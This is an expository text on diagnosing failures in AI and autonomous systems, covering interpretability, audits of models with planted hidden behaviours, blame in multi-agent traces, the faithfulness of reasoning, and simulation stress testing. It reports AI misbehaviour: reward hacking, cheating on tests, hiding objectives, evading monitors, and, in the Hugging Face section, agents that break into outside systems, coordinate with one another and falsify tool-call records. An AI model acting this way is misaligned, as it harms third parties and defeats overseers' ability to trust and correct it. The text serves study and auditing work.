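Careful experiments can still leave more than one possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check for "A without B" and "B without A" and accept either.

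The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave every right answer with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical steps such as "and" and "or". On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit's activations. That made more than 45,000 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

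When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained one network to do several tasks, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. No network had exactly one interpretation. These are toy networks, and the researchers accept that large ones might behave differently. But they think anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear should have to show why.

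Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, also found the problem in GPT-2. In a standard task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that could do the task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared only 96, but each gave the right answer every time.

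Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits are valid accounts of how the model does the task, and that neither is merely a backup. Another of their results makes this less certain. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though the remaining network contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. The second circuit can do the task when almost everything else is switched off, but that doesn't show that it does the task in the complete model.

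Yavuz reached a similar result without shrinking the model. He tested every subset of each 12-unit group. On 17 of the 28 questions where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no units in common could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the model's initial margin was small, so a small effect was enough. He chose the dividing line between small and large margins after seeing some of the data, so the pattern is tentative and needs testing on other models.

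Having several explanations may not matter if they all lead to the same repair. In the dispute about dormant pathways, Wu and colleagues replied that their explanations could still predict and control a network's behaviour. But explanations that fit every test so far can give different predictions for the next case. Suppose two circuits both reproduce a car's braking in 1,000 recorded scenes, but one responds to the shape of a pedestrian and the other to movement. Their predictions would differ for a pedestrian standing still in the road, so testing that case would show which one to trust.

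### Checking an explanation by its predictions

In their 2020 roadmap, Porter and colleagues at IDA had already proposed making such predictions a formal part of testing. They recommended that testers obtain, verify, validate and accredit a model of what drives a system's decisions before drawing conclusions about untested cases. Such a decision model describes which information the system uses and how that information changes its behaviour. It can be incomplete, as long as its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose.

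One example is a car that seems to detect the edge of the road. In many places, the ground rises at the edge because of a kerb or a bank, so the car may have learned to detect the rise instead. If so, it would pass every test on such roads but drive off a cliff, where the ground falls away. Hundreds more tests on roads with kerbs would not show whether the car detects the edge or the rise, but one simulated road beside a drop would.

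The procedure has four steps:

1. Testers obtain a decision model. If the software works through readable steps, they can take the model from the design. For a neural network, they have to vary the inputs and measure how the outputs or activations respond. In a hybrid system, they can feed artificial inputs into one module at a time and then into longer and longer chains of modules.
2. They make an early check of whether this way of deciding could work at all. If a car finds the edge of the road by its painted lines, an expert can see that it will fail on gravel, without any further tests.
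3. They use the model to predict what the system will do in new situations, and compare the predictions with what it does, first in simulation and then in live tests.
4. If the predictions hold up well enough, the responsible officials accept the model for a stated use.

In the third step, testers look for unpredicted behaviour, whether good or bad. If the model predicts that a car will fail to detect a pedestrian and the car stops, the result is welcome but the model is wrong, so testers have less reason to trust its other predictions. Bad behaviour that the model predicts is easier to deal with, because commanders can write rules to avoid the situations that cause it.

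Porter and colleagues recognised that this plan is circular. Testers need a simulator that reproduces whatever matters to the system, but for a neural network they don't know what matters until they have a decision model. The IDA team proposed alternating between simulation and live tests, correcting both the simulator and the decision model as testing proceeds. Testers also have to rule out broken hardware each time a prediction fails.

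Correct predictions support a decision model only for situations drawn from the same mix as the tested ones. The same limit applies to failure rates. Outside that mix, testers can rely on the model only if they have identified the right cause of the decision.

### Does internal access help investigators?

Researchers can test whether internal access helps by planting a fault and asking investigators to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

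The teams could use behavioural tests, tools for reading the model's internals, and analysis of its training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team that failed had no access to them. The result supports giving investigators the training data, but it does not show how much the internal tools contributed. It is also weak evidence about other cases, because it comes from only four teams and one model.

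Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to make larger comparisons. They planted 14 behaviours in language models, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. They planted the behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. To hide it, they trained the models on answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and for half of the models they also penalised confessions.

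The investigator was a language-model agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and it received one extra tool at a time. It made ten guesses at the end, and the researchers counted a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. They ran each combination of tool and model 16 times.

| Extra tool | Looks inside? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
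| None | – | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied attempts to make the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must begin with | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second language model to write a wide range of prompts for the investigator. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

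The five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents but without the penalty for confessing. They lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models trained with the penalty to hide their behaviour. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the penalty, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

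Internal tools did help with some behaviours. In one version of the model, ordinary chat exposed a planted scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can name, raised this to 8. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14, but two of the outside tools reached 15.

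Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped expose this. Three of them recorded activations from 50 general questions, which may never have triggered the behaviour, so the recordings may have contained no sign of it. The tool that made the model write users' messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

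The agent also failed to use some good readings. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have done better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the design of the tools to matter less as agents improve.

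AuditBench measures how well investigators discover an unknown behaviour. After a crash, investigators already know the behaviour and want its cause, so the poor results for internal tools don't show that those tools would be poor at diagnosis. The researchers also planted each behaviour through short, narrow training, so it may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training.

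Sheshadri and colleagues cite two other studies of planted behaviours that give some support for examining a model's internals. In a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only observe inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Minder and colleagues gave an agent the differences between a model's activations before and after extra training. The agent identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. An investigator can make this comparison only if the developer has kept the earlier version of the model.

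## What can the trace of a language-model agent tell an investigator?

The trace of a language-model agent shows what information the agent received, what it did and what reasoning it wrote down. The trace alone seldom shows which step made the task fail, because an early mistake can carry through many sensible-looking steps before anyone notices it.

Suppose a team of agents has to buy paint for a hall with 240 square metres of wall. The walls need two coats, and the budget is €400. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and tools.

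| Step | Agent | Recorded event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the paint's coverage, then the quantity, then an order |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens the shop's page: a litre covers 12 m² with one coat, and a 10-litre can costs €95 |
| 3 | Researcher | Reports that a litre covers 12 m² with both coats |
| 4 | Calculator | Divides 240 by 12 and gets 20 litres |
| 5 | Buyer | Puts two cans in the basket, for €190 |
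| 6 | Checker | Confirms that two cans hold 20 litres and cost less than €400 |
| 7 | Buyer | Places the order |

The painters run out of paint after one coat. The visible error is the order in step 7, but steps 4 to 7 all follow from the misreading in step 3. With the right coverage, the calculator would have returned 40 litres, and four cans at €380 would still have been within budget.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Write *Z*(*τ*) = 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ for the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected. For a failed run, the decisive step is

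*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

The word "earliest" is needed because more than one correction may work. The checker could also have saved the order by reopening the shop's page in step 6, but step 3 came earlier.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later agent is responsible for catching a mistake, the decisive step is the one where that agent fails to catch it. Under this rule, the decisive step would be step 6 if the checker's instructions told it to verify the coverage. Developers using the first rule would look for the fault in the researcher, and those using the second would look in the checker, so two investigators can disagree about the decisive step even when they agree on everything that happened.

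### Running the task again

Both definitions depend on a run that never happened. Even if step 3 had been correct, the calculator might have made its own mistake, or the shop might have had only three cans. To find out, investigators have to restore the state before step 3, insert the right coverage and let the agents continue.

One such rerun proves little, because language models usually choose their tokens partly at random. Investigators should do several reruns with the mistake corrected and several with it left in. If the agents order enough paint in nine of ten corrected reruns and one of ten uncorrected ones, the correction very probably made the difference. If they succeed in about half of each, the correction probably didn't make the difference.

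Reruns also show that many mistakes are harmless. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the software around a language model, describes an experiment that inserted single faults into 297 traces of solved tasks and replayed them. Of the 3,868 faults, 35.7% made the task fail. The share ranged from 99.2% for faults that duplicated a retry loop to 0.4% for faults that cut off part of the context. An investigator who stops at the first mistake in a trace may therefore have found one that made no difference.

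Some runs can't be repeated, for example because a website has changed or the developer has withdrawn the model. The agents may also not be at fault. The shop's page could have given the wrong coverage, or a faulty test could have rejected a good result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the test and the environment before blaming an agent, for instance by changing only the environment and checking whether the failure persists. It recommends leaving the cause unresolved if the trace still doesn't identify a single one, and saying what observation is missing.

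### Inputs as well as outputs

A trace that keeps only what each agent wrote would omit the shop's page in step 2. The investigator would see a wrong coverage figure but could not tell whether the researcher had misread the page or copied it correctly. Chen and Wang's team examined 184 failures recorded this way and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them.

They then collected 220 failures with fuller records, including each agent's inputs, its instructions and the design of the system. A language-model agent that searched these records found the decisive step in 30% of cases. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it found the step in 17%. Its accuracy at naming the responsible agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%, perhaps because the agents' roles are often clear from what they write.

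In the same study, letting the investigating agent rerun the system raised its accuracy at identifying the decisive step from 30.3% to only 33.3%. The agent first chose candidate steps from the trace and then tested them by rerunning the system, so it could confirm a candidate but was unlikely to find a decisive step it hadn't chosen to test.

### How often automated readers find the right step

Reading traces takes people a long time. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, labelling the 184 failures in Who&When, the collection that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

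Zhang and his co-authors asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to do the same work using three methods: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it reported a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but with only 14.2% accuracy. On the longest logs, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

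Those figures are now out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) correctly identified the agent at fault in 72.3% of the same 184 failures and the step at fault in 52.7%. The method maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one case, a web agent retrieved a table of films, but a second agent left out one film when comparing two rankings, and the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly traced the error to the comparison, because the table had contained the missing film.

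Part of the improvement comes from newer models. The halving method found the exact step about 14% of the time in 2025 and 31.5% to 37.5% of the time in Deng's experiments. The two studies averaged their results differently, so the gain is approximate.

Scores vary even more between collections of failures. The table gives the best results reported in two 2026 papers, *DeFA* and *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues). For Who&When Pro, the step figure covers 300 text traces, and the agent figure covers the 89 of them that came from multi-agent systems.

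| Collection | Source of the failures | Average steps | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Ordinary runs | 22 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | Inserted errors | 7.5 (whole collection) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Ordinary runs | 156 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Long traces seem much harder to diagnose, although the tasks also differ and a "step" means something slightly different in each collection. In half of the LongRCA failures, at least 48 more steps followed the decisive one. Always naming the role most often to blame in each group of tasks would score 40.3%, so the 51.1% for naming the agent is less impressive than it looks.

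Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) reported another early score in *TRAIL*. They annotated the errors in 148 long traces, and the best model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at finding them. That model is well over a year old. The LongRCA result is a more recent indication of how hard long traces are, but it isn't directly comparable because the task there is to find one decisive step rather than all kinds of errors.

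### A high score for the wrong reason

Who&When Pro should have the most trustworthy labels. *ReCast* (2026) reports that it was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed, so the change that caused the failure is known. But inserting an error can leave other marks on the trace.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting program to score each step using only that step's text. In the two agent systems that recorded written reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs. The program can't detect that a step contradicts an earlier one, so it must have relied on how the inserted errors were worded.

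One of the two systems had an even simpler clue, because its agents' written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. A rule that chose the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time. Language models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels also scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error.

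Two models without this training lost at most 9 points in the same test, so they had mostly relied on something else. Deng's method also uses models without this training, so its 80.3% may not come from such clues. But the figure doesn't show that the method would do as well on natural failures. In another collection, Xu and Gao's word-counting program found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones.

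### Do people agree on what went wrong?

Human labels are also uncertain. In *LongRCA Bench*, pairs of annotators who read the same trace chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Two experts later settled the disagreements. The best program scored 24.1%, but because people often disagree on this task, some of its answers that were marked wrong may be defensible.

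Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 20% by chance, *κ* is 0.875. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a *κ* of 0.91 for agreement on the decisive step in customer-service traces averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 in programming traces averaging 120.

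People can also agree on the kind of failure without agreeing on where it happened. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted failures into 14 kinds, such as repeating a step, ignoring another agent's message or checking a result badly. Their annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.88. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the work covers more than 1,600 traces and highlights poor coordination and system design as well as errors by individual models. These labels describe a failure more than they diagnose it. "Checked the result badly" fits the paint order, but an investigator can't tell from that label whether the checker had bad instructions, lacked the shop's page or ignored it.

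Results differ on whether automated readers are better at identifying the kind of failure or its location in the trace. *VERSE* reports that they identify the kind far more reliably. Deng and colleagues found the reverse on Who&When Pro, where their best accuracy was 41.0% for the kind of error and 80.3% for the step. The clues that Xu and Gao discovered may explain part of the difference, since they reveal an error's location but not its kind.

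An imprecise diagnosis can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues passed their diagnoses to a program that writes advice for agents, the agents' accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual method. Developers can also combine many diagnoses. In the 2025 Who&When experiments, GPT-4o was often wrong about individual failures, but all three reading methods correctly identified which agent in one system made decisive errors most often.

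### Can investigators believe the written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the action. The researcher in the paint example might write "the page gives the coverage for both coats", which would explain step 3. But the model could have produced the wrong figure for another reason and then written a sentence that fits that figure.

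Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model changed its answer to A with the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. They checked whether the written reasoning in those cases mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

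In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw in almost every case, but in most of the tasks its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time. An investigator therefore can't rule out a factor in a decision just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

A hint of this kind is so easy to use, though, that a model can pick answer A without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that if a task is too hard for a model to solve without writing down intermediate steps, those steps are part of the computation rather than an explanation added afterwards. When they repeated earlier experiments with harder versions of the bad behaviour, the models'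 reasoning exposed it. Models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor.

The two results are consistent, because written reasoning is weak evidence about small influences on an easy choice and stronger evidence about a long plan. Emmons and colleagues also distinguished faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a particular kind of behaviour from the reasoning. Reasoning that omits many influences can still reveal that an agent plans to cheat.

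In Xu and Gao's 2026 experiments, removing the written reasoning from one system's traces made three untrained models 42 to 46 percentage points worse at finding the faulty step, from a starting accuracy of 56–59%. But Xu and Gao inserted the errors by giving the agent an extra instruction at that step, which may have made its reasoning there unusually revealing. The result also shows only that the reasoning helps readers locate a mistake, not that it faithfully describes how the agent made it.

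Monitorability can also change from one model to the next, so a measurement made on an older model may not apply to the one that failed. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its latest flagship model. To test whether a stated reason affected an action, investigators can remove that reason from the trace and rerun the step, or intervene on the model's activations if they have access.

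### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

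The investigators had two main sets of records. One contained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board they were not supposed to have. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. To check one set against the other, the investigators took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

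About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the automated scorer for their tasks worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They had already found the expected answers another way, but assumed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers found that way.

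That assumption was false, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. In the terms used for other autonomous systems, their world model was incorrect. The investigators could establish this because OpenAI knew how the scorer worked. Without the written reasoning, an outsider might have assumed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions.

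To measure motives more broadly, METR had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
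| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling model classified about 60 agents as motivated primarily by the scorer and about 30 by solutions or earlier attempts. METR warned that it had not had time to check the labels carefully and that the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might read earlier attempts to learn about the scorer. Many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them.

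The reasoning also showed that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Searches of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

METR was less certain about concealment. The agents tried to make their transcripts look legitimate to the scorer, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of tool calls. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests. METR considered extensive undetected tampering unlikely but could not rule it out, since a successful falsification might leave no sign. A trace is reliable evidence of an agent's actions only if the agent can't alter the software that records them.

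The agents did not seem to try to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR did not know why, but suggested that OpenAI's practice of trying not to train on written reasoning might have contributed. The searches found little reasoning about deceiving people, but they could not have found reasoning that an agent never wrote down.

The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that the investigators would have noticed if it had.

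OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR said that the report noted any omission important to its conclusions. METR also couldn't run the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down after the incident, so it couldn't test whether the attack would still happen if the model were told how the scorer worked. The false assumption is a plausible cause of the attack, but nobody has confirmed with a rerun that correcting the assumption would have prevented the attack.

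The investigation did not cover how the agents came to behave this way during training. The transcripts record what the trained models did and wrote, so they could not have shown which parts of the training made this behavior likely.

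## How can simulation find failures that ordinary testing would rarely meet?

Simulation can find rare failures because testers control the simulated world. They can make unlikely conditions common, or use a program to search for combinations of events that make the system fail. A failure that a fleet of cars would encounter once in a million drives may turn up within a few hundred runs. The failure is also easier to diagnose than a crash on the road, because testers know exactly what happened in the simulated world and can repeat the run while recording more data.

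### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

Testers may want to find an example of a failure or to learn how often failures happen. The Stanford AI Lab splits the first aim into finding any failure and finding the most likely one. In each case, testers vary the disturbances, the parts of the environment that change by chance, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors and the moves of other drivers.

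The success rate of a search for failures is different from the system's failure rate in ordinary use. In an aviation study described below, a search program found near-collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between aircraft with a warning system. When other researchers drew encounters at random from the same kind of traffic model, a later version of the system had a near-collision about 1.7 times in 10,000. The 18% measures how well the program found near-collisions, and the risk to passengers is far lower.

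The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to draw the disturbances at random, as they would occur in reality, and count the failures. This is called Monte Carlo simulation. If the true rate is *p* and testers make *n* independent runs, the standard error of their estimate, as a share of *p*, is

√((1 − *p*) / (*pn*)) ≈ 1 / √(*pn*)

Estimating a failure's probability per run, *p*, with a relative standard error of 10% takes *n* = 100/*p* random runs. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is 100 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. At one second per run, a single computer would take about three years. Three million runs without a failure would only put an upper limit on the rate.

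In the NASA presentation *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) call this method inefficient and inaccurate for rare failures. They also warn that speeding up the process may make the probabilities misleading. Importance sampling speeds it up and then corrects the probabilities.

### Making rare events common

Suppose one real drive in 1,000 is icy, but testers make half of their simulated drives icy. Failures on ice will then be overrepresented. To correct for this, the testers count each failure on ice as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure, and each failure on a dry road as 0.999/0.5, or about 2 failures.

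The general rule follows from one line of algebra. Write *p*(*x*) for the real probability of a disturbance *x*, *q*(*x*) for the probability the testers give it, and *f*(*x*) = 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. As long as *q* is never zero where a failure is possible,

failure rate = Σ *f*(*x*) *p*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*x*) [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*)

The last sum is an average over runs drawn from *q*, so testers can estimate it by averaging over their *n* runs:

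estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) *w*(*x*ᵢ), where *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

The saving can be enormous. Imagine a car that measures the distance to a pedestrian with an error that follows a normal distribution, and that brakes too late if it overestimates the distance by more than 4.75 standard deviations. This happens about 1.02 times in a million. Testers could instead draw the errors from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, so that about half the runs fail. With the error *x* in standard deviations, the weight is

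*w*(*x*) = e^(−4.75*x* + 4.75²/2)

A failure exactly at the threshold counts as about 1/79,000 of a failure, and one a standard deviation beyond it as about 1/9,200,000. The number of runs depends on how much these weighted results vary. The average of their squares is

e^(4.75²) × *P*(error > 9.5) ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻¹²

The square of the failure rate is about 1.03 × 10⁻¹². For a standard error of 10%, testers therefore need

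*n* = (6.6/1.03 − 1) / 0.1² ≈ 540 runs

That is nearly 200,000 times fewer than 100 million. The example is easier than real testing, because the testers knew the threshold in advance and only one quantity varied. In practice they have to find the dangerous region first, for instance by running some simulations, shifting the distribution towards the runs that came closest to failing, and repeating.

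Long runs cause further trouble because each run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If testers strengthen each of 100 independent gusts by half a standard deviation, the weights of ordinary runs can differ by a factor of 20,000, and a few runs then determine the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) write in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that existing methods do not scale to systems that make long sequences of decisions, and they propose making the sampling distribution depend on the current state. A simulator could then strengthen the gusts only when an aircraft is close to the ground.

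### How a sampling plan can hide a failure

A badly chosen distribution can give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose the same car has a second fault. If it underestimates the distance by more than 4.5 standard deviations, it brakes so hard that the car behind hits it. This happens 3.4 times in a million, so the true failure rate is about 4.4 in a million. But errors drawn from a distribution centred on +4.75 fall below −4.5 only about once in 10²⁰ runs. The testers would report a rate of 1.0 in a million with a standard error of 10%, and repeating the experiment would give nearly the same answer.

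The formula is still right on average, because a run that reached the second fault would have a weight of more than 10¹⁴, enough to make up for all the runs that missed it. But nobody will ever make enough runs to see one.

Testers can guard against extreme weights by drawing a tenth of their runs from the real distribution, which keeps every weight below 10. That wouldn't help here, because 54 ordinary runs would almost certainly miss a failure that happens 3.4 times in a million. If testers knew about both faults, they could centre half the runs on each. A small standard error is therefore no evidence against failures in regions that the runs never reach, and testers need another way to look for those.

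### An adversary that learns

Adaptive stress testing is one such way. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The method has four parts:

1. The simulator contains the system under test and its surroundings. In the main experiment, two aircraft approach each other, each with its own copy of ACAS X and a simulated pilot who takes five seconds to respond to the first instruction.
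2. The disturbances are the pilots' own manoeuvres. A statistical model based on US radar data gives the probability of each.
3. The reward is a score for each run. A near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, earns a bonus. A run without one loses points according to how far apart the aircraft stayed. Each step also adds the logarithm of the probability of its disturbance.
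4. The adversary is a learning program that chooses the disturbances, receives the reward and tries again, favouring choices that have scored well.

The logarithms steer the adversary towards likely failures. Adding the logarithms of several probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, which is the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose one near-collision needs three manoeuvres with probabilities of 0.1 each, and another needs two with probabilities of 0.5 each and a third with a probability of 0.0001. The first scores −6.9 and the second −10.6, so the adversary keeps the first. Without this term, it could always succeed with an absurd manoeuvre, such as making a pilot dive at the other aircraft at the last moment.

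The penalty for distance lets the adversary learn before it has caused a failure, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 6,000.

The adversary also has to divide its time between promising choices and untried ones. Lee and colleagues used a tree search that picks the choice with the highest value of

average reward so far + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of visits to that point in the run and *n* the number of times the adversary has made that choice there. They set *c* to 100. After 100 visits, a choice tried 50 times gets a bonus of about 30, and one tried twice gets about 152. The adversary will therefore go back to the neglected choice unless its average reward is more than 121 points lower.

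The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that did not reveal its internal state. The adversary therefore worked by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, the starting numbers that determine its output. The same seeds always give the same run, so an investigator can replay a failure from a short list of seeds.

### What the adversary found

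Lee and colleagues found 18 near-collisions from 100 starting positions with two aircraft. In several of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Few had a single cause, and more often a turn, a change of altitude and the delay all contributed.

Simulations with three aircraft produced 25 near-collisions from 100 starting positions, some of which exposed a design flaw. The aircraft agree in pairs on which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go round it. In these runs, all three received conflicting messages, so they all followed the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about the flaw and were working on it, so its rediscovery is good evidence that the method finds real faults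 as well as freak manoeuvres.

When a search finds nothing, testers can't tell whether the system is safe from that starting position or the adversary was too weak to find a failure. Some of the failures that a search does find don't matter. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40 °C, which is physically impossible, and they note that judging such cases takes people who know the operating environment. The radar-based probabilities helped with this in the ACAS X study, but they came from a model of how pilots normally fly. Lee and colleagues thought that some of the sudden manoeuvres were even rarer than the model predicted, because it left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive.

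The researchers also ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, the system it was to replace, and rewarded the adversary when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. These counts don't measure which system is safer, for the same reason as the 18%, but the runs are useful for diagnosis. In several of the 28, TCAS had given its warning earlier, while ACAS X had waited because its designers wanted fewer unnecessary alerts, a trade-off like the one in setting the radar's detection threshold.

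To see whether the adversary's learning mattered, Lee and colleagues gave the tree search and plain random simulation the same computing time on the same laptop, with 100 starting positions. The tree search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while random simulation found none at any of the time limits they tried. However, random simulation is the weakest baseline they could have chosen. *Stress testing autonomous racing overtake maneuvers with RRT* reports a smaller advantage for guided search in simulated car racing. A search that grew a tree of possible races towards dangerous situations found several times as many crashes as a random search. For some of the driving programs, it found tens to hundreds of times as many in the second half of the track.

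### Looking for the edge of good behaviour

Testers can learn much more about the cause of a failure from two runs that differ in one small detail, only one of which fails, than from a single crash. If an underwater drone hits a rock in a strong current, at night, with a low battery, a tester can't tell from that run alone which of these conditions mattered.

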